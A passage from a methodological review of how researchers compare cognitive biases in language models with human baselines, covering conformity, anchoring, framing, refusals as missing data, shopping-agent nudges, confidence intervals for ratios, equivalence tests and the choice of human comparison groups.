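The next table gives the results for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B without a personality. Conformity means agreeing with a group that unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, as in Solomon Asch's experiments. Anchoring is measured on the index that runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (estimates as far apart as the anchors).

| Effect | Human baseline in PsyAgentBench | Textbook task, not named | Textbook task, named | Invented task, not named | Invented task, named |
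|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Anchoring index | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing gap, in points | 50 | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 |
| Sunk cost gap, in points | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the prompt did not name the experiment, the model chose the sure option almost every time under both framings, so there was no framing effect. Naming the experiment produced a larger gap between the framings than the one found in people. The model was thus less or more biased than people depending on whether the prompt included a phrase that no ordinary user would write.

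The framing gap was larger for the invented scenario than for the famous one, so the model was not simply repeating the published percentages. It may have learned the general idea that people avoid risk with gains and take risks with losses. The name of the experiment could also work as an instruction. Giving the model a framing problem while telling it that it is in a study of anchoring would help separate these explanations, but PsyAgentBench doesn't yet include that test.

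Memory of a particular experiment explains Llama 3.3 70B's conformity better than gpt-oss-120B's. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama followed the group in 46% of textbook trials but only 4% of invented ones. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 97% of textbook trials and 86% of invented ones, so its behaviour depended much less on the familiar content.

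Four of the five main experiments used only gpt-oss-120B, and each version of the framing test had a single scenario. All six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's study showed a framing effect, so the near-zero gap may be specific to this model or scenario. The human baselines also come from earlier research. The 50-point baseline for framing matches the result from the 1981 students. The model's 62-point gap is slightly larger than that baseline, but about twice the 29 points found in Many Labs 1.

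The lack of a sunk cost effect needs similar care. The prompts said that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. People might also be less inclined to continue after reading that, so the 35-point baseline could be too high for this version.

A model can still recognize an experiment when its name is left out, and paraphrasing doesn't reliably prevent this. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a study of how models memorize test questions, concludes that rewording counters only word-for-word memorization and that detecting other kinds requires genuinely new material.

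Recognition does not guarantee a human-like result, however. Liu and colleagues found that models could usually identify the classic experiments but still failed to reproduce many of the results. Rewording the tasks or removing identifying details changed the measure of the models' agreement with people by at most about 5 points. They conclude that identifying a study and simulating its participants are separate abilities. Researchers therefore need to test whether recognition explains each bias, since it may move a model's result towards the human one, move it past the human one, or have no effect.

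### More or less anchored, depending on the question

The anchoring results in PsyAgentBench hardly changed when the prompt named the experiment. They depended on whether the model could know the answer. On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was exactly 0 with every combination of personality and naming. On questions about invented commodities, it ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model's estimates nearly matched the anchors.

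People fall between these extremes because they often know something about a quantity but not its exact value. The human baseline of 0.49 comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions about real quantities, where such partial knowledge is common.

A researcher could therefore make the model look either more or less anchored than people by choosing the items. Suppose the model scores 0 on known facts and 0.95 on invented quantities. If a quarter of the questions concern invented quantities, its average is 0.24, about half the human baseline of 0.49. If three-quarters do, its average is 0.71, almost one and a half times the baseline. Both comparisons use the same baseline, although people would presumably also rely more on the anchor for invented quantities.

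A high anchoring index on invented quantities may not be a bias. If a model has to estimate the price of an unheard-of commodity and the prompt contains only one number, that number may be the best available clue. Testing for bias would require anchors that the prompt clearly describes as random and questions on which the model has partial knowledge. People would also have to answer the same questions, because the published human index covers a different mix of knowledge.

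### Copying what people did

A model can also copy human behaviour described in its prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They added that people preferred one of them, for example by choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount of one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of either currency with equal probability.

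When the sure amount was also 10 units, following people's preference did not reduce the expected payoff, and the models followed it in 37.5% of sessions. When the sure amount was 5 units, following that preference halved the expected payoff, and the models still did so in 17% of sessions.

Copying other people's choices can make sense if they might know something about the currency. To remove that reason, Yechiam and Tarabeih changed the reported choices so that people took 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the two equally would do the same, so these choices don't show a preference for Tenits. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. GPT-4o's written answers described the choices as a preference in every session.

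The models also copied behaviour from fictitious experiments on loss aversion. Qwen's loss aversion coefficient (λ) averaged 1.74 after it read about loss-averse participants and about 0.93 after it read about participants who favoured gains. GPT-4o's coefficient shifted in the same direction, but by less. Whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583 made almost no difference.

In the last study, the models read abstracts from meta-analyses of loss aversion. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 without an abstract. It was 1.79 after the abstract by Brown and colleagues, which reports an average of 1.96 in people, and 1.04 after the abstract of a later reanalysis, co-written by Yechiam, which found hardly any loss aversion. The disagreement between human averages can therefore carry over to the model, and a comparison with people may partly measure which paper the model was shown.

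The prompt in this last study told the models to use only the information provided, so they copied the abstract partly because they were following instructions. The study also tested the effect of text in a prompt, which may differ from the effect of text in training data. It had no human participants, so it can't show that models follow other people's choices more than people do. It does show that background material about human behaviour can change the bias a researcher wants to measure, which is a practical risk for bias tests. In a follow-up, when GPT-4o considered all the lotteries together instead of one at a time, it copied loss aversion only where doing so cost it nothing.

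### Refusals remove some answers more than others

Models sometimes decline to answer, especially when a question touches on race, sex or the treatment of groups. Refusal rates often vary with the condition, topic or persona, and the remaining answers can then give a false picture of the bias. If refusals were unrelated to what the answer would have been, they would only reduce the amount of data.

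PsyAgentBench includes an experiment in which participants divide points between members of their own arbitrary group and another. People tend to favour their own. When given no personality, gpt-oss-120B refused 14% of the time in the textbook version and 24% when the prompt also named the experiment. With invented groups, naming the experiment reduced refusals from 19% to 10%. With either personality, the refusal rate never exceeded about 4%. Because different shares of answers are missing from each condition, any difference in favouritism may come partly from the refusals.

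The refusals nearly went unnoticed. At first, the software counted them as formatting errors because it did not recognize the curly apostrophes in the model's apologies.

A small number of refusals can remove a large part of a dataset. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a Llama model completed a personality questionnaire 15 times and refused 37 of 1,500 questions, or 2.5%. But each profile needed enough valid answers on every trait, so the refusals eliminated five of the 15 profiles. The model refused no questions when told to show a trait strongly, so only the default condition lost data.

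An invented example shows how much refusals can matter for a framing gap. Suppose we ask a model a question 100 times under each wording. Under the gain wording, it chooses the safe option 60 times and never refuses. Under the loss wording, it chooses the safe option 30 times, gambles 50 times and refuses 20 times.

| How to treat the 20 refusals | Safe option under the loss wording | Framing gap in points |
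|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 37.5% | 22.5 |
| Count them all as safe choices | 50% | 10 |
| Count them all as gambles | 30% | 30 |

The model could look more or less biased than Chandramouli and Gernand's students, who showed a 19-point gap, depending on how its refusals are counted. Reporting the whole range would be more honest than dropping the refusals without comment.

People skip sensitive questions too, but in a different pattern. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with respondents to the European Social Survey. The two questions people skipped most often were about their position between left and right (about 15% gave no answer) and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (about 13%). At least one model refused each question completely, so the main analysis excluded both, even though most people had answered them.

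A model can also give a cautious answer instead of refusing, which is harder to detect because no data are missing. Cui and colleagues found much lower replication rates for experiments on race, gender and ethics. According to Tsinghua University's account, models tended to choose ethically "safe" answers even when told to ignore social norms.

### When only behaviour matters

A hospital that uses a model may not care whether the model's answers resemble those of a sample of people, or whether it learned a bias from a textbook, because patients still receive different advice if the wording of a case changes the model's answer. This objection is largely right for a claim about one system in one use. The researcher can measure the behaviour directly by running the model a thousand times with the hospital's own prompts and settings, and can compare the shift in percentage points with that of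 doctors who read the same cases.

A comparison based on d is still flawed, because the patients experience the shift in the advice, not that shift divided by the spread of repeated runs. Not every test is relevant, either. If gpt-oss-120B shows a framing effect only when the prompt names the experiment, the hospital learns little from the effect about consultations in which nobody mentions framing.

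The reasons for the behaviour matter again when a claim goes beyond the tested prompts. A bias that depends on familiar wording may disappear in a new case, while one that depends on missing knowledge may grow. Lin separates claims that a model shows a pattern of behaviour from claims that it can stand in for people or works as the human mind does, and asks for more evidence for more ambitious claims. For direct comparisons of scores, he also wants evidence that the same score means the same thing for people and models. This is sensible for a rating of "emotionality" or "susceptibility", but less important when counting how often each recommended surgery.

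Comparing only average behaviour can hide differences in how a bias is distributed. Suppose an irrelevant number raises every price estimate from a model by 5%, but among people it raises one estimate in ten by 50% and leaves the rest unchanged. The average shift is the same. Someone who asks one person will usually get an unaffected estimate, while everyone who asks the model will get one that is 5% too high.

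## How to calculate the comparison with human uncertainty included

A comparison between a model and people involves two estimates, and both contain error. Researchers can easily reduce the error in the model's estimate by collecting more answers, but they often treat the human estimate as exact. A study of shopping agents is a good example for showing how to include both errors, because people and models chose between the same products and the conclusion is expressed as a multiple.

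### Seventeen agents and 30 people

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced ABxLab, software that edits each web page before an AI agent reads it. The agent had two products from the same category of a mock online shop open in separate tabs and was told to add the best one to the cart. The products' prices differed by at most 50% and their customer ratings by at most 10 points out of 100.

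In two-thirds of the trials, the software also placed a nudge under one product's title. The ten nudges included "This product is a best seller!", a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". Two were negative, including a warning that the sale was final, and these counted as nudges towards the other product.

Fifty product pairs, ten nudges and three conditions (no nudge, first product nudged, second product nudged) make 1,500 trials. Each of 17 models, the newest from 2025, completed all 1,500 trials. Cherep and colleagues then recruited 30 people online, who each made 50 choices from the same trials, so the human total is also 1,500 choices.

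In each trial, the analysis compares the product that has a feature, such as a higher rating, with its rival. A shift of 10 points means people chose the product with the feature about 55% of the time and its rival 45%. The largest possible shift is 100 points.

| Feature of the product | Shift in people, in points | Significant in people? | Shift in some of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed first | 4.0 | No | GPT-4.1 Nano 90, Claude 3.5 Haiku −35.4 |
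| Higher rating | 5.0 | No | o4 Mini 81.2, GPT-4o Mini about 20 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | No | GPT-4o Mini 34.3, o3 15.2 |
| Nudge | 9.9 | Yes (p < .05) | Claude Sonnet 4 37.2, GPT-5 13.4 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents were often 3 to 10 times as susceptible as people, or more, and on the project's website they call the agents "far more susceptible than humans". Averaged over the four features, the shift was about 7 points in people and between 13 and 31 in the models, which is roughly two to four times as large. The bigger multiples come from single features, such as ratings, where o4 Mini's multiple is 81.2 / 5.0, or 16.

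The multiple of 16 for o4 Mini is very uncertain because the human shift of 5.0 points is not significantly different from zero. If the true human shift is 10 points, the multiple is 8. If it is 1 point, the multiple is 81, and if it is zero, the multiple is undefined. The 30 people's choices are consistent with all three possibilities.

### How uncertain the human shifts are

The text of the paper gives no standard errors for the human shifts, but the significance levels allow a rough estimate. An estimate with a p-value of .05 lies 1.96 standard errors from zero, and one with a p-value of .01 lies 2.58 standard errors from zero. If the p-value for the human nudge effect is between .01 and .05, its standard error is therefore between

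$$\frac{9.9}{2.58} \approx 3.8 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{9.9}{1.96} \approx 5.1$$

points. Adding 1.96 standard errors to 9.9 puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at 17 to 20 points. GPT-5's shift of 13.4 is inside the human interval, while Claude Sonnet 4's shift of 37.2 is far outside it.

The true standard error could be somewhat smaller or larger than this. Cherep and colleagues adjusted their p-values for the number of tests, which raises them. If that adjustment covered only the four human shifts, the standard error could be as low as 3.3, but GPT-5 would still be inside the interval. The standard error could also be larger, because they allowed for similarities between choices that shared a nudge or a product category, but not between choices by the same person. If some people are much easier to nudge than others, the human shift is less certain than the p-value implies.

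When a shift isn't significant, we can calculate only a minimum for its standard error. The human shift for price is 9.4 points, so the minimum is about 9.4 / 1.96, or 4.8 points, and the upper end of the human interval is at least 18.8. The reasoning model o3, at 15.2, is inside that interval. GPT-4o Mini, at 34.3, would be inside only if the standard error were about 13 or more.

For ratings, the minimum standard error is 2.6 points. A standard error of 4.5, in the middle of the range for nudges, would give an interval from about −4 to 14. Under the most pessimistic assumption, that each person either always took the higher-rated product or always took the other one, the 1,500 choices would contain no more information than 30, and the standard error would be about 18 points. The interval would still end at 41, half of o4 Mini's shift. Even this small human sample is therefore large enough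 to show that o4 Mini relied on ratings much more than people like these do on average.

### Is following the ratings a mistake?

The instruction was to choose the best product, and it included no information about the user's tastes. A higher rating is some evidence of quality, and a lower price is an advantage when the ratings are equal. Neither is obviously irrelevant, so a large shift towards the higher-rated product need not be a bias. People may even have given the ratings too little weight.

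Cherep and colleagues' concern is reasonable, though. They cite De Langhe and colleagues (2016), who found that customer ratings often correlate poorly with more objective measures of quality. The agents nevertheless treated even a small advantage in ratings as almost decisive, and a larger one rarely made them much more likely to choose the higher-rated product. In one example from the paper, a pair of headphones had a rating of 70% based on two reviews, which is too little evidence to settle the choice.

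The experiment has no independent measure of quality, so it can't show that the agents chose worse products than people did. The agents relied less on ratings and more on price when the prompt included a statement that the user didn't care much about other customers' opinions.

It is much clearer that the order in which the agent views the products should not matter. But GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the product it viewed first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to avoid it.

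Some nudges are better reasons to choose a product than others. A claim that a product is available only for the next hour gives no information about its quality, but an expert recommendation might, and a free second item is worth money to anyone who wants two. The human nudge effect seems to come largely from the Wirecutter recommendation, perhaps the most informative of the ten nudges. Comparing people and models on only the uninformative nudges would be a better test of bias, but people made only about 100 choices with each nudge, so the standard error for one nudge would be about 10 points, as large as the average human effect.

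Inattentive participants could also have made the measured human shifts too small. If three in ten choices were random clicks, a shift of 14 points among attentive people would appear as 9.9, and attentive people would be slightly easier to nudge than GPT-5. Cherep and colleagues asked participants for a brief reason for each decision, which could help identify careless answers.

### The difference between two uncertain shifts

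Whether a model's number falls inside the human confidence interval is only a rough check, because it ignores the model's own error. A claim of "more biased than people" needs an interval for the difference:

$$(m - h) \pm 1.96\sqrt{s_m^2 + s_h^2}$$

Here m is the model's shift and h is people's shift, and s_m and s_h are their standard errors. Suppose the human standard error is 4.5 points for both nudges and ratings. For the models, 1,000 independent nudged trials would give a standard error of about 3 points, but 4 is a reasonable assumption because some trials are similar to each other.

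The difference for Claude Sonnet 4 is 37.2 − 9.9 = 27.3 points, with a standard error of √(4² + 4.5²), or 6.0. The 95% interval runs from 15.5 to 39.1, so the claim that Claude Sonnet 4 was easier to nudge than these people is well supported. For GPT-5, the difference is 3.5 points and the interval runs from −8.3 to 15.3, so either GPT-5 or these people could have been easier to nudge.

The formula treats the two errors as independent. In ABxLab they probably aren't, because people and models saw the same products and nudges, and an unusually persuasive nudge would increase both shifts. Researchers who have data on the individual choices can account for this by analysing people and models together and testing whether the nudge effect differs between them, as Haverals and Martin did with authorship labels.

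All 17 comparisons also use the same human average, taken from the same 30 people. If those people happened to be unusually hard to nudge, every model would look too susceptible. The finding that every model's average shift was above the human average is therefore much weaker evidence than 17 comparisons with different groups of people would be.

### Fieller's interval for a multiple

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that the usual standard error formulas break down when a ratio's denominator is uncertain and close to zero, because tiny changes in the denominator then produce enormous changes in the ratio. The classic solution, which E. C. Fieller published in 1940, avoids dividing by the human shift. If the true multiple is ρ, then m − ρh should be zero apart from sampling error. Fieller's interval contains every ρ for which m − ρh is not significantly different from zero.

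When the two errors are independent, the limits are

$$\frac{mh \pm \sqrt{m^2h^2 - (h^2 - z^2s_h^2)(m^2 - z^2s_m^2)}}{h^2 - z^2s_h^2},$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For Claude Sonnet 4, mh is 368.3, the bracket with the human numbers is 20.2 and the bracket with the model's is 1,322. The square root comes to 330, so the limits are (368.3 − 330) / 20.2 and (368.3 + 330) / 20.2, or about 1.9 and 35.

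| Comparison | Difference in points, 95% interval | Multiple | Fieller's 95% interval for the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, nudges | 15.5 to 39.1 | 3.8 | 1.9 to 35 |
| GPT-5, nudges | −8.3 to 15.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 to 13 |
| o4 Mini, ratings | 64.4 to 88.0 | 16 | Above 5.8 or below −21 |

These results support the claim that Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly twice as easy to nudge as people, or more, but they don't justify repeating the estimate of "3.8 times." If the human p-value is just under .05, the upper limit of 35 no longer applies, and the ratio has only a lower limit of about 1.8.

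The result for o4 Mini is odd because the human rating shift is not significantly different from zero. In that case, Fieller's method excludes only a range of multiples, here everything from −21 to 5.8. Either o4 Mini's shift was at least 5.8 times as large as the human one, or the human shift was in the opposite direction, meaning that people slightly preferred the lower-rated product. The data put no upper limit on the multiple. If the model's shift is also close to zero, the method may not exclude any values.

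An interval without an upper limit is awkward to publish, but Franz points out that no method can remove the problem, because any method that always gives finite limits can fall far short of its stated confidence level. The Taylor or delta method, a common shortcut, approximates the ratio with a straight line and gives Claude Sonnet 4 an interval from 0.3 to 7.2. It works well only when the denominator is many standard errors from zero, and the human nudge effect is only 2.2 standard errors from zero. Treating the human number as exact is even worse. The resulting interval, from 3.0 to 4.5, looks precise because it leaves out the main source of error.

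Reporting a multiple only when the human shift is significant doesn't solve the problem either, because it can make AI look less biased relative to people than it is. Suppose the true shift is 5 points for people and 20 for a model, so the true multiple is 4. If the human estimate has a standard error of 4.5, it must be above 8.8 to be significant, and the published multiple could then be no higher than 2.3.

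### Other samples and individual people

The intervals so far concern the average of people like the 30 participants. To claim that a model is more biased than practically any comparable group, researchers need the prediction interval for human samples, which adds heterogeneity (tau) to the standard error. One sample of 30 people cannot provide a tau, but it is possible to calculate how large tau would have to be to change the conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4 is 27.3 points above the human average, so it falls inside the interval only if

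$$1.96\sqrt{\tau^2 + 4.5^2} \ge 27.3,$$

which requires a tau of at least 13 points. For the disease problem in Many Labs 1, even the upper limit for tau was only about 8 or 9 points. If shopping nudges vary between samples to a similar degree, Claude Sonnet 4 is outside the range for comparable groups. GPT-5 is inside it whatever the value of tau.

"More biased than most people" is a claim about individuals, so testing it requires a separate shift for each person. The average shift of 5 points for ratings could mean that one person in 20 always chose the higher-rated product and the rest ignored ratings. In that case, 5% of people would follow ratings more closely than o4 Mini.

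Neuropsychologists have a similar problem when they compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. Crawford and Garthwaite's modified t-test divides the patient's distance from the group average by slightly more than the group's standard deviation, because the group is itself only a sample:

$$t = \frac{x - M}{SD\sqrt{(n+1)/n}}$$

Here x is the patient's score, and M, SD and n are the group's average, standard deviation and size. The result converts to a percentile, the share of people expected to score lower. *Implicit Extraversion Face–Trait Judgements in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, a study of people with lifelong difficulty recognizing faces, used the test with younger controls, older controls and both together, and the classifications were the same each time. Researchers comparing a model with people could check in the same way whether the model's percentile depends on the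 choice of human group.

Suppose the 30 people's individual nudge effects had a standard deviation of 20 points around their average of 9.9. Then t would be 1.34 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.17 for GPT-5, placing them at about the 90th and 57th percentiles.

The 90th percentile probably understates how unusual Claude Sonnet 4 is. Each person made only about 33 choices with a nudge, so each person's measured shift has a standard error of about 17 points, and most of the assumed spread would be noise. Removing that noise leaves a standard deviation of about 10 points for people's true shifts, which would put Claude Sonnet 4 above the 99th percentile. Researchers can estimate the true spread with a multilevel model, which separates differences between people from the randomness in each person's choices.

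A group of 30 people also limits how extreme a model can be shown to be. Even if the model's shift were larger than each of the 30 people's shifts, and every shift were measured perfectly, up to about 10% of similar people could still have a larger shift than the model.

### Testing whether a model is "as biased as people"

The interval for GPT-5's difference from people includes zero, but it also includes a difference of 15 points, which is more than the whole human effect. It would therefore be wrong to report that GPT-5 was as easy to nudge as people. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of those conclusions were based on a non-significant result.

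To show that two shifts are similar, researchers must first decide how large a difference would matter. They then test whether the difference D is significantly above the lower bound, −Δ, and significantly below the upper bound, Δ:

$$t_L = \frac{D + \Delta}{SE}, \qquad t_U = \frac{D - \Delta}{SE}$$

With large samples and a 5% error rate, t_L must be at least 1.645 and t_U at most −1.645. Equivalently, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie between the bounds. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) uses this rule with bounds of ±5 percentage points, fixed before the main runs. That study compares conditions within models, but the rule also works for comparisons with people.

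For GPT-5 with bounds of 5 points, t_L is (3.5 + 5) / 6.0, or 1.4, and t_U is (3.5 − 5) / 6.0, or −0.25. Neither passes its test. The 90% interval runs from −6.4 to 13.4, so the data show neither a difference nor a similarity. Lakens calls such a result undetermined. With enough data, a result can also show both a difference and a similarity, as when a difference of 2 points is clearly above zero but too small to matter.

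Choosing the bounds is the hard part. One of Lakens's examples is a replication, with 184 people, of a study in which exposure to organic food made people's moral judgments harsher. The replication found a difference of 0.03 on a 7-point scale. Its bounds of 0.384 were set at the effect size that the small original study had a 33% chance of detecting, and the result passed both tests. When neither theory nor practice suggests a bound, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough data to detect.

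That last rule is risky for ABxLab. With a standard error of 6.0 and a true difference of zero, an equivalence test has an 80% chance of showing equivalence only if the bounds are about 18 points in each direction. Those bounds are nearly twice the human effect of 9.9 points, so even an AI completely indifferent to nudges would count as differing from people by too little to matter. For a claim of "as biased as people", the bounds should be well below the human effect.

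### More trials or more people

Cherep and colleagues ran over 80,000 trials with models, including further experiments with equal prices or ratings, but more trials reduce only the model's part of the error. With the standard errors assumed above, the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and people is uncertain by 11.8 points in each direction. If Claude Sonnet 4 answered an infinite number of questions, the human standard error of 4.5 points would remain, and the difference would still be uncertain by 8.8 points. Even then, an equivalence test with bounds of 5 points could not succeed, because the 90% interval would extend 7.4 points in each direction.

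Repeating the same trials would reduce even the model's error by less than the number of trials suggests. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing model evaluations, cites Miller (2024), where standard errors that accounted for such repetition could be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

The same problem applies to people who make many choices each. In percentage points, the squared standard error of the human nudge effect is roughly

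$$s_h^2 = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{100^2}{N},$$

where σ_b is the standard deviation of people's true shifts, K is the number of people and N is the total number of choices with a nudge. Extra choices from the same people reduce only the second term. The next table assumes that σ_b is 20 points and that two-thirds of all choices include a nudge.

| People | Choices per person | Standard error of the human shift, in points |
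|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 500 | 3.8 |
| 300 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 300 | 50 | 1.5 |

Collecting ten times as many choices from the same 30 people would reduce the human standard error less than spreading the original 1,500 choices over 300 people. Even if the model were measured perfectly and there were no true difference, an equivalence test with bounds of ±5 points would need a human standard error of about 1.7 points to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. The standard error with 30 people is 4.5 points, so reaching 1.7 would take about 210 people making 50 choices each.

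Five choices per person would be enough to estimate the average shift but not the model's percentile, because one person's shift can't be estimated from three or four nudged choices. A claim that a model is more biased than most people therefore requires a large group and many choices from each person.

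## Choosing a defensible human comparison class

Recruiting 210 students instead of 30 makes a human baseline more precise, but students are still the wrong comparison group for software that will replace loan officers. The right group depends on the claim, so researchers should write the claim down before they recruit anyone. If the model is meant to make real decisions, it helps to ask who would otherwise make them.

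### Who would decide without the model

If a model replaces a decision-maker, the comparison class is the people who now do the job, with their usual software, time limits and incentives. Sometimes the baseline is a procedure. For example, if two claims handlers now estimate each loss and average their figures, the model should be compared with that average. Averaging cancels many individual errors, but not a bias that both handlers share.

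Students are cheaper to recruit than professionals, but whether they can stand in for them depends on the bias being measured. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested 71 analysts, over half of one European country's national risk analysts, and 118 master's students in related subjects. The analysts showed less confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, even on questions unrelated to national risk, which the researchers had not expected. But analysts and students were equally prone to think themselves less biased than other people. A student baseline would therefore make a model that replaces these analysts look too good on confirmation bias, but would make little difference when measuring whether it thinks itself less biased than others.

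Expertise may matter less for anchoring. In *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues gave 124 people, from medical students to practising physicians, medical scenarios containing an earlier assessment. The earlier assessment swayed them, and the effect did not vary significantly with training, although a sample of 124 could easily hide a moderate difference. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants. It found an average effect size (d) of 0.58 in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without, and only preliminary evidence that legal expertise changes the effect.

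Professionals can also resist one bias better than another. *Can professionals "keep the tiller straight" in organizations?* reports that professionals coped better with reworded workplace problems than with decoy options, and that junior and established professionals did not differ in this pattern. The comparison is rough because the scores come from two different tasks. Still, researchers cannot estimate professionals' bias by subtracting a standard amount for expertise from a student result.

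When a model only advises people, the outcome depends on their bias as well as the model's. Suppose patients who choose alone have a framing gap of 30 percentage points, a model's recommendations have a gap of 40 and a doctor's have a gap of 20. If patients follow their adviser half the time and otherwise choose as they would have alone, their final gap is 35 points with the model and 25 with the doctor. If the model's gap were 25, the patients' final gap would be 27.5, smaller than with no advice but larger than with the doctor. Claims about an adviser should therefore compare it with both no advice and the other advisers its users could consult.

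The calculation also needs the share of advice that people follow. Most of the evidence on that comes from lay users and crowd workers, who are the wrong people to study for professional settings. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that 20 of 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice used these groups.

A model that simulates people, by contrast, is meant to be exactly as biased as they are. Its baseline is the population it simulates, and being less biased than that population is an error. General-purpose models often fail to match a given population. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' answers to personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries. On average, the answers were more individualist than the survey data, and the gap for Nigeria was more than twice the average. For Japan, the answers were less individualist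 than the survey data.

Models also tend to make populations too alike. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), four models estimated how people in 90 societies judge everyday behaviour, and the estimated differences between societies were less than half the measured size. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that a model told to answer as a "typical person" gave answers close to those of Catholic Europe, and that its answers also varied too little. These studies concern values and norms, so a researcher who wants to simulate a bias still needs to check how much responses shift between conditions in the target population, and how much that shift varies.

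### Claims about people in general

Some claims compare AI with "humans" in general, without specifying a job or user. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) object that no single group can represent the species. They put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT, collected 1,000 responses to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. Across 262 variables, GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay and furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

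For each nation, they then calculated how strongly GPT's answers correlated with the average human answers. Across the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the correlation weakened as that distance grew (r = −0.70). GPT's answers were most like those of people from societies that psychologists call WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.

They found a similar pattern in a task of choosing which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD societies more often pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

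Atari and colleagues think the training data is the most likely cause. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) confirms the resemblance in newer models but presents evidence against that explanation. AceGPT-7B, a model aimed at Arabic speakers, did not move towards Arab values, and Chinese models trained heavily on Chinese text also gave Western-looking answers. The paper attributes the pattern more to the test, which consisted of ten survey questions asked in English. If that is right, a bias test in English could also make a model look more like Americans than the same test in its users' language would.

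Neither study measured cognitive biases as shifts in answers between conditions. In the 19-country replication of prospect theory, such shifts varied somewhat less between countries than the answers themselves did. So the correlation of −0.70 does not show that framing effects change with distance from the United States. It is a reason to test people in several distant countries before writing "humans" in a title. A claim about American adults doesn't need those tests if it is supported by a good sample of American adults.

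### The same test under the same conditions

Even a well-chosen group of people is a poor baseline if they take the test under different conditions from the model. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from the study of language and infants between competence, which is what a creature or system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, poor motor control makes babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they reveal that knowledge by staring longer at objects that float without support.

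Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fairer. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. In one experiment, an image classifier had labelled a pattern of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which people would hardly say unprompted. When people also had to choose from the machine's list of labels, they agreed with it more often than expected by chance, so part of the strange answer came from the limited choice of labels.

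A bias test can mislead when people and the model are tested under different conditions. If a model must reply "A" or "B" while people may also answer "no preference", a difference in how much their answers shift may come from the answer options. But equal conditions are not always the goal. Suppose a claims handler has four minutes per file and a model has no such limit. To learn whether the model is inherently more prone to anchoring, researchers should give the handler more time. To learn what will change when the model takes over, they should keep the four-minute limit, because handlers currently work under it.

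The human baseline may also depend on what people did just before the test. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had people chat with a bot before it gave them a choice problem. Some answered simple questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others compared a chain of performers, each described by reference to earlier ones, and had to remember the details of the last. In a variant of the disease problem, the framing effect (Cohen's h) was 0.21 after the simple chat and 0.73 after the complex one. If choices divide about evenly, those values correspond to gaps between the two framings of about 10 and 36 percentage points. A model with a 20-point gap would look about twice as biased as people who had the simple chat, but only a little more than half as biased as people who had the complex one.

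The evidence for this change is weaker than the published intervals suggest. Pilli and Nallur report 95% intervals of −0.001 to 0.410 for the simple chat and 0.52 to 0.94 for the complex chat. But they split 548 people across three problems and four conditions, or about 46 per group, which implies a standard error of about 0.21 for each effect. The intervals therefore seem to extend one standard error in each direction instead of two, and the published p-values are consistent with this. If so, the difference between the two effects falls just short of statistical significance.

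The complex chat did not strengthen every bias. Among 1,100 other participants, status quo bias in a budgeting problem was almost the same after either chat (0.78 and 0.79). Researchers therefore can't apply the same correction for mental effort to every human baseline. If the model will replace people who decide at the end of a demanding task, the human participants should do that task before deciding.

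### What to report about the human sample

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the broadest case for better human baselines in AI research. They drew on measurement theory and the literature on AI evaluation to build a framework for designing, running and reporting baselines. They turned the framework into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

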